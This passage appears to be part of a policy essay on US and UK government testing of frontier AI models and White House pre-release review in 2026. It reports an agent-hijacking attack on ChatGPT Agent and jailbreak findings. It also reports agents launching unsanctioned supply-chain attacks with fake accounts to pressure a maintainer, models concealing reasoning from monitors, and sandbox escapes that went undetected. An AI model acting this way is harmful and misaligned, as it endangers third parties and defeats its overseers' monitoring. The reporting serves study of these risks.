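| Testers | The institute, working closely with its British counterpart | The centre and evaluators from across government, in classified settings where needed |
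| Stated purpose | Research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Voluntary product improvements, and government knowledge of AI capabilities and foreign competition |

Models without safeguards matter for testing because companies train their products to refuse dangerous requests. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the tester learns that the refusal works but not how much help the model could otherwise give. Testing a version without the refusal training shows what a criminal could get by defeating the safeguard or stealing the model. Only the developer can supply such a version of an unreleased model.

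By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial number for a small office, but it is poor evidence of influence because it leaves out how long each test lasted, what the testers found and whether a company delayed anything as a result.

Neither announcement gives the centre a right to publish what it finds. In 2024 the institute promised the companies feedback, and in 2026 the centre promised to share information and gain a clear understanding "in government". Later that May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

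The centre can decline to run a test, and it can report a bad result to other officials, but it cannot block a release or order a fix. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. As a check on companies, the centre can find out some of what they do but has little power to refuse them what they want.

A company could also leave. The announcements mention no penalty for leaving, and the government would lose its early view of that company's models. In 2024, a company that left would have faced some embarrassment and lost the help of government experts. By the summer of 2026, it would also have annoyed an administration that had just used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Fear of losing access can lead a testing agency to keep quiet, but that fear was therefore probably weaker in 2026 than the voluntary terms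 suggest.

### What the centre can do without the companies

The centre relies less on a developer that publishes its model's files, as several Chinese developers do, because testers can download the files, run the model on their own computers and try to strip out its safeguards. The centre evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and has since assessed two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Their developers could not have punished the centre by ending its access.

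Testers can use a released product that runs on the company's computers just as any customer can. They have to work through the safeguards, and the company may close their accounts if they keep asking about weapons. They cannot test an unreleased model without the company's agreement.

The published record partly fits this division. Two 2026 letters from members of Congress, one from each party, cite only evaluations of Chinese models. Fear of losing access to American models might explain why the centre was more open about foreign ones, but politics might also explain it. Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, quotes an instruction to the centre from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan: "publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China". Under that instruction, an office with guaranteed access to every American model might have published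 the same reports.

The centre is also short of money. Transformer puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than that total on one congressional primary in Manhattan. Britain's testing institute has roughly six to eight times the centre's funding, depending on whether the loan counts, and more than three times its staff. If each American tester cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $15 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computers. AI companies can also offer researchers shares, which federal agencies cannot.

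The centre's staff are more skilled than its budget suggests. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The rest of the government has less expertise. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal agencies lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity even to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for electricity. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in 2026, the centre's director held technical meetings with them and with Anthropic, so the government learned about the danger partly from the model's developer.

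The centre depends on AI companies in two distinct ways. It relies on their judgement when its own staff lack skill, a problem Congress could reduce by paying for more testers. It also lacks legal access, so even excellent testers must wait for a company's permission, whatever the centre's budget. The fusion objection's premise about access holds for the centre in both ways, but the shortage of skill looks less severe than critics usually suppose, because in at least one case the centre's testers found something the company had missed.

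### Flaws that companies repaired

In July 2025 the centre worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the centre's team had early access, which helped it learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product.

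The team found two new conventional vulnerabilities in the software around the model. At first it thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

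This is the best evidence for voluntary testing. A few specialists with a friendly contact at the company fixed a serious security flaw in a day, whereas a regulator that waited for powers to inspect and fine would have needed years of legislation. OpenAI had no reason to resist, since a hijacked agent would have harmed its customers and its reputation.

The case does not show, however, that only a government partner could have found the flaws. The testers attacked a product that was already on sale, and they used ChatGPT Agent to help. Early access gave them a useful start, but a talented outside team might have managed without it. OpenAI's account of its work with the British institute supports the claim better. The institute's testers received versions of models without certain safeguards, prototypes of the safety systems and the hidden reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI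 acknowledges that some of the failures they found would have been much harder for attackers without such access to discover.

Governments also know things that companies do not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) singles out their expertise in national security, including cybersecurity. This helps explain why companies take part voluntarily, and it means that each side depends on the other. If a company left, it would have to judge some dangers without the government's specialists, and the government would have to judge the company's next model without seeing it.

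The public learned about this work largely from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice, credits the centre with helping to improve security and directs readers to the companies' blogs for descriptions of the improvements. Both companies described flaws they had already repaired, and readers had no comparable account of any they had decided not to fix. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic hid a finding.

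The American centre's contribution became harder to see in 2026. Transformer observed that OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers found but none from the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. If so, its work may have made the models safer, but the public would have no way to judge either the companies or the centre.

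### How the White House took charge in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (2026) quotes a milder version from a Commerce official, who thanked Burns and said that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the paperwork. The post went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

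At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House, The Information reports* (2026) summarises that reporting.

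In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing reviews of models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to a growing fear that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That fear justified leaving out details of how a model breaks into computers, which might help a criminal, but officials could still have published whether the model passed.

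The ban was narrower than some later accounts imply, since NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still publishes research on methods and some results on Chinese models. It lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after news of the order broke. In July the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents and invited comments, until February 2027, on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people to do harmful or difficult tasks. However, Khanna complained in August that its latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship.

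Members of both parties objected to the silence. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He praised the centre as a trusted resource for American companies and did not ask it to oppose them, so not all of its supporters in Congress want it to act as a check on those companies.

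Fall resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, Fall's appointment was always meant to be short and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November there was still no permanent director. The Associated Press then reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

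The administration had meanwhile planned a more formal change. In October a White House official told The Information that three senior members of the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, found that the department had also cut the ban on political interference from its scientific-integrity policy after a dispute over a Census Bureau report. That change did not concern AI, but it removed a written rule that a tester under pressure might have appealed to.

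Observers disagree about whether all this made the centre less important. In July, Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had elevated the centre's work as a way to judge which models were a real advance. Transformer wrote that the White House had sidelined the centre, because it had little influence over the decisions to block Anthropic's models or to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Both can be true, because the White House wanted the centre's tests but did not want its staff to decide what to do about the results.

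### Fusion with industry or control by the president

The White House ordered the centre to stop publishing a week after OpenAI had called for it to be strengthened. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. These facts fit poorly with the claim that fusion with industry silenced the centre, since one would then expect the companies to have asked for the silence, or the staff to have kept quiet for the companies' sake. Closeness to the industry as a whole also does not easily explain Burns's removal, which apparently happened partly because Burns had worked for one of the industry's leading companies.

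OpenAI's support for a stronger centre is weaker evidence than it might seem, because developers benefit from an office that finds security flaws free of charge and cannot block their products. In 2024, OpenAI raised concerns about SB 1047 but welcomed a federal agreement without penalties, and its later support for the centre is consistent with that preference.

Companies could also influence the centre through the White House. According to Transformer, several business leaders were among the people with influence over the president who competed to shape the decision on Mythos. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. If they are right,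 presidential control would extend the White House's closeness to companies to an office that had been somewhat separate from both.

Yet the same White House had approved export controls against Anthropic, so it was willing to hurt a leading company. On balance, the changes of 2026 look mainly like control by the president. They support the fusion objection only in part, because they show that a testing body can lose its independence without companies causing the loss. The immediate result for the public is similar, because people aren't told which models are dangerous whether companies have captured the tester or the government has silenced it.

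The remedies differ, and some conflict. To make the centre less dependent on companies, Congress could give it a legal right to test models, its own computers and enough money to hire staff. To protect it from the president, Congress could fix the director's term, limit the grounds for dismissal and require the centre to publish its findings. Moving the centre into the White House might make companies take it more seriously, and supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring prominence and perhaps funding. But the move would also make it easier for a president to suppress an awkward result. Separating the centre from the president without giving it legal access to models would leave a small office that relies on companies' goodwill and has no powerful backer.

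The bills Congress was discussing in mid-2026 dealt with only part of this. As Transformer describes it, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law, raise its annual funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would give the centre $100 million and a new role licensing the private organisations that audit frontier models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, though it might not protect the people who run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a statutory basis since 1974, but Trump still dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025.

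## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has tried to make its government less dependent on AI companies by hiring people who could otherwise work for them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, as the American centre does, but AISI has several times the money and staff. If regulators are tied to the industry because they need its expertise, Britain should have loosened that tie more than any other country.

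### Expertise inside government

The government founded AISI in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety, as a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025. It recruited its early leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist for much of this time, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

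AISI has reported a budget of £66 million a year. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, with much of the higher salaries coming from a special allowance for technical skill. Paying 100 specialists the top rate would take less than a quarter of the budget. AISI also has priority use of publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol.

With these resources, AISI can do some research without asking a company's permission. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI and university researchers had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

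### Access without legal powers

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it cannot impose fines. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still described the institute as "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute hoped instead to work with them on practices that might later become formal standards.

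AISI gets unreleased models through voluntary arrangements. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer. Some companies have also let its staff attack their internal systems for monitoring models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presented the results of two years of this work and drew on tests of more than 30 systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. However, its testers needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one model generation than in an earlier one, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. The government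 praised the companies' "huge strides" and said the report was not meant to recommend policy. AISI could publish its findings and help fix the safeguards, but it could not refuse a release because testers had got past them, as a licensing authority could have done.

### Findings unwelcome to developers

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, where AISI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations.

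In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people would install. The model submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt did no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

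AISI then looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This time other AI models simulated everything outside the agent, so nothing could reach a real target, and AISI turned off the filters meant to block hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had tested the model, and the contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for the institute's work on alignment and on monitoring.

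On 2 December 2026 AISI published a broader warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which studied how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. In tests before release, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main numbers.

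In one experiment, researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model can do this much without writing anything down. In another experiment, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

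AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the most complicated escapes. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the released product would escape, but the rise since earlier models is still bad news for developers who rely on monitoring.

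AISI published all this while its access depended on the companies' goodwill. These reports would be hard to explain if common interests or fear of losing access reliably kept testers quiet. But publishing them probably lost AISI less goodwill than it might have. Anthropic did its own investigation of Mythos 5, and every developer wants to know whether its monitors work. AISI could also hardly have hidden an incident that involved outsiders.

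AISI's openness also has limits. The newest model in the sandbox tests, which had an unnoticed escape rate of 32 per cent, appears only under the codename DERWENT, and AISI did not disclose which company had made it. Such confidentiality is presumably one of the conditions of early access. Researchers can still learn about a general trend, but customers and legislators cannot put pressure on the company responsible.

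### The same companies as suppliers to the state

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In the same statement, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

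In July 2025 the government also signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible uses of AI in justice, defence and education, along with investment in data centres. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would help build an assistant for jobseekers on the government's main website. Companies also fund research that AISI organises. AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as intended, had £27 million by February 2026, and its backers include Anthropic.

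The name change narrowed the institute's work less than critics might have expected. AISI has since published research on chatbots that flatter their users, whether chatbots misinform voters, and whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. These subjects have little to do with national security in the usual sense.

The commercial agreements matter more to the fusion objection because they confirm its second premise for Britain, that the state overseeing the companies also wants their products and their success. AISI itself places AI "at the heart of the UK's plan to kickstart an era of economic growth" when introducing its research. AISI has no duty to promote the industry, but the department above it does. The department therefore has something close to a dual mandate, and its minister has to weigh a bad test result against a promised investment.

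Nothing published so far suggests that these agreements led AISI to soften a finding. Anthropic had the earliest agreement, and AISI's most damaging reports in 2026 were about Anthropic's models. The agreements would be more likely to matter if Britain wanted to stop or delay a release, because a minister whose department ran services on Anthropic's models would have something to lose by refusing the company. AISI has no power to stop or delay a release, so no minister has had to make that choice.

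### The American request of September 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations without first giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of such tests. Anthropic had not explained its decision or linked it to the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), though the timing, a month after the incident report, made it look as though the company might be punishing AISI.

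A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico had learned that the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, had helped to stop the American centre from publishing reviews in June. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners, and explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic's announcement fits this account, as it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and described work with the government to give others access.

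Anthropic's decision had caused concern in Britain before the request became public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears there that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The immediate damage was smaller, partly because AISI was not ready to run all its usual tests. It had paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after the July incident and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October.

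The restriction lasted weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relays the newspaper's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Access did return, since the December tests included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

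In the earlier illustration of a model-access agreement, the agency risked its access only by publishing something damaging. AISI appears to have lost access to Mythos 5.1 for a reason unrelated to its conduct towards Anthropic. Access turned out to require the consent of both the company and the American government, and AISI's hundred specialists could not substitute for either. A minister lobbied successfully for access, but a body that owes its access to a minister has another reason to avoid embarrassing that minister.

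### How far expertise answers the first premise

AISI considerably weakens one part of the objection's first premise, that regulators need staff who work for the companies. Its researchers design their own tests, find flaws the companies have missed and can dispute a company's reading of the results. Those who have worked inside an AI company are also better placed to guess which internal test results to ask for than the FAA's officials were with Boeing.

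However, expertise may increase an agency's need for access to models. The December study required unreleased versions without safeguards, which a less skilled agency would have had little use for. In the illustration, skill raises *v*, the value of future access, so the agency has more to lose. Skill also lowers *q*, the chance that companies withdraw, because they would lose some of the best free testing available. AISI's publication record suggests that the effect on *q* has so far been at least as strong as the effect on *v*.

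Parliament could legally require any company that sells frontier models in Britain to give the institute access to them. A company could then no longer simply decline, but if the US government forbade it to share a model, Britain's main remaining sanction would be to keep that model off the British market. That threat becomes less credible as more public services run on the same companies' products.

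In October Narayan prepared to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The legal changes Butcher describes are more modest. They would require operators of critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but AISI's access to models would remain voluntary.

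## The US review of new AI models before release

The testing centre at the Commerce Department could only examine models and give advice. In June 2026 other parts of the US government began to influence when companies released models, and within two weeks they had kept the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models from most customers. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government approval before release although no law requires it.

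These events support the fusion objection if the government and the leading companies used the new power together at everyone else's expense, and count against it if the government used that power on the companies.

### From Mythos to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that it alarmed officials in Washington. In May the White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model before its developer released it to other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House shelved the draft, and on 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

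The order, number 14409, describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. A developer contacts the government while a powerful model is still in development.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, assesses the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests are classified. The NSA's director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
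3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone outside gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before the public can.
5. The developer releases the model more widely, at a time the order leaves open.

Every step is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models is meant "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but the disclaimer ruled out mandatory approval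 of that kind.

A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems, so there is a good reason to let some organisations use it first. If power companies and banks get it a few weeks early, they can repair their systems before criminals have the same tool. However, the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access may last.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

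At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 sold to the public. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

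Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick's reason was officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had prompted this fear by describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026).

Anthropic thought the evidence was poor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's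 safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but the weeks of cooperation with government testers did not prevent the directive.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls usually cover goods, or the technical knowledge needed to make them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the regulations a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. The same regulations, though, do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software as this kind of export, even though skilled engineers can use it to reconstruct something like the original code.

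The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, ending a standoff that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts as lasting 18 days. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. The government had shown that it could take a model off the market without first having to prove in court that it had the authority to do so.

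### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model ready while Anthropic's models were still off the market. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. No American administration had made such a request before a launch.

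OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had told the government who the companies were, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

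OpenAI complied and waited 12 days for clearance, six days less than the 18 that Anthropic's models spent under controls. But OpenAI only had to postpone sales, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work. This gave other developers a reason to comply even without a law requiring it.

On the day OpenAI released its preview, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The phrase came from an earlier voluntary order and now defined who was exempt from a compulsory one.

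### A framework that companies could read and the public could not

The June order called for a fuller "voluntary framework", which the White House finished by its own deadline of 1 August. Officials did not plan to publish it, but on 4 August they went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who were briefed on it. Axios learned that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, few employees would have access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged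 companies to submit a nearly finished model, presumably because test results from an early version may not apply to the released one.

The framework explicitly imposes no restrictions after release on developers of open models, whose files anyone can download. Officials told the companies at the briefing that they might extend the review to these models later, The Daily Signal reported.

Attempts to get the text have mostly failed. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that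 in early November the administration refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain's testers had reason to care about the second question after the White House intervened in September.

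The Washington Examiner reported that Trump also announced an AI task force that month, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Like the NSA's part in the June order, Clayton's appointment gives authority over AI to officials who are used to working in secret. The appointment alone does not show whether they will use that authority for or against the companies.

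### The fusion reading

J. Benton Heath made the fusion argument most fully in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published by Just Security on 8 June, four days before the export controls. Heath borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how powerful states can cut others off from a crucial point in an economic or information network. In Heath's view, the second Trump administration governs largely by controlling such points, which let it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress or the usual rule-making procedure.

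The June order could turn access to the best AI models into another chokepoint. The NSA designates a model by a secret method, and the developer and the government agree on who may use it. The order does not require them to release the model to the public, so they could keep a powerful model to themselves and chosen partners for years. Heath argues that companies would take part willingly because they have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the state's help in protecting their lead. They would also gain the title of trusted partner and a say in who else receives it.

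Heath also points out that the order asks agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Altman endorsed the order when it appeared. The same day, OpenAI published a nine-page policy paper that also assumed a network of approved partners.

This is a strong argument about what the order allows, but it doesn't establish whether the government and the companies have used the order that way. Most of the evidence on that question appeared after Heath wrote.

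### The coercion reading

Other critics think the companies received orders but no share of the power. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article and the later list of open questions, argues that the export controls served as a threat to every developer, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's organisation is on the left and opposes Trump on most things, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement a "licensing system in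 disguise".

Some of the commentators in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were never very frightened of Fable and wanted to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The quarrel may have made officials more willing to act, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the White House also restricted OpenAI's model that month, though with a request rather than the order it sent Anthropic.

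### Which reading fits the events

Asking who wrote the framework does not settle much, because the text is secret. The industry had some influence on the June order, since the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some had asked for 14. In August the invited companies discussed a document that officials had already finished or nearly finished. Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) calls it a draft, and Axios calls it complete. That looks more like consultation than joint authorship, though there may have been earlier conversations that were not made public.

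Anthropic and its customers lost both of the company's leading products for more than two weeks. The White House restricted OpenAI's new model before Anthropic's were back, when OpenAI might have expected to gain from its rival's absence. A cartel run jointly by the government and the leading companies would have been unlikely to begin by shutting out two of those companies. The clearest winner was the White House, which gained a say over releases that Congress had never given it.

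Smaller companies have a real grievance, but it is too narrow to support the fusion reading. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they worry officials are shaping policy in talks with a few dominant firms, to the benefit of closed models. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes how more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture".

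Yet the review puts its burden on those same large companies. A start-up with an ordinary model can release it at any time, as can the developer of any open model, however capable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the exemption may help foreign rivals of the companies that fusion is supposed to protect. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that unclear rules were already driving American companies to cheaper Chinese models.

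The harm to small firms comes later, if they succeed and approach the frontier. They cannot find out when the review will start to apply to them, while their larger competitors have at least been briefed.

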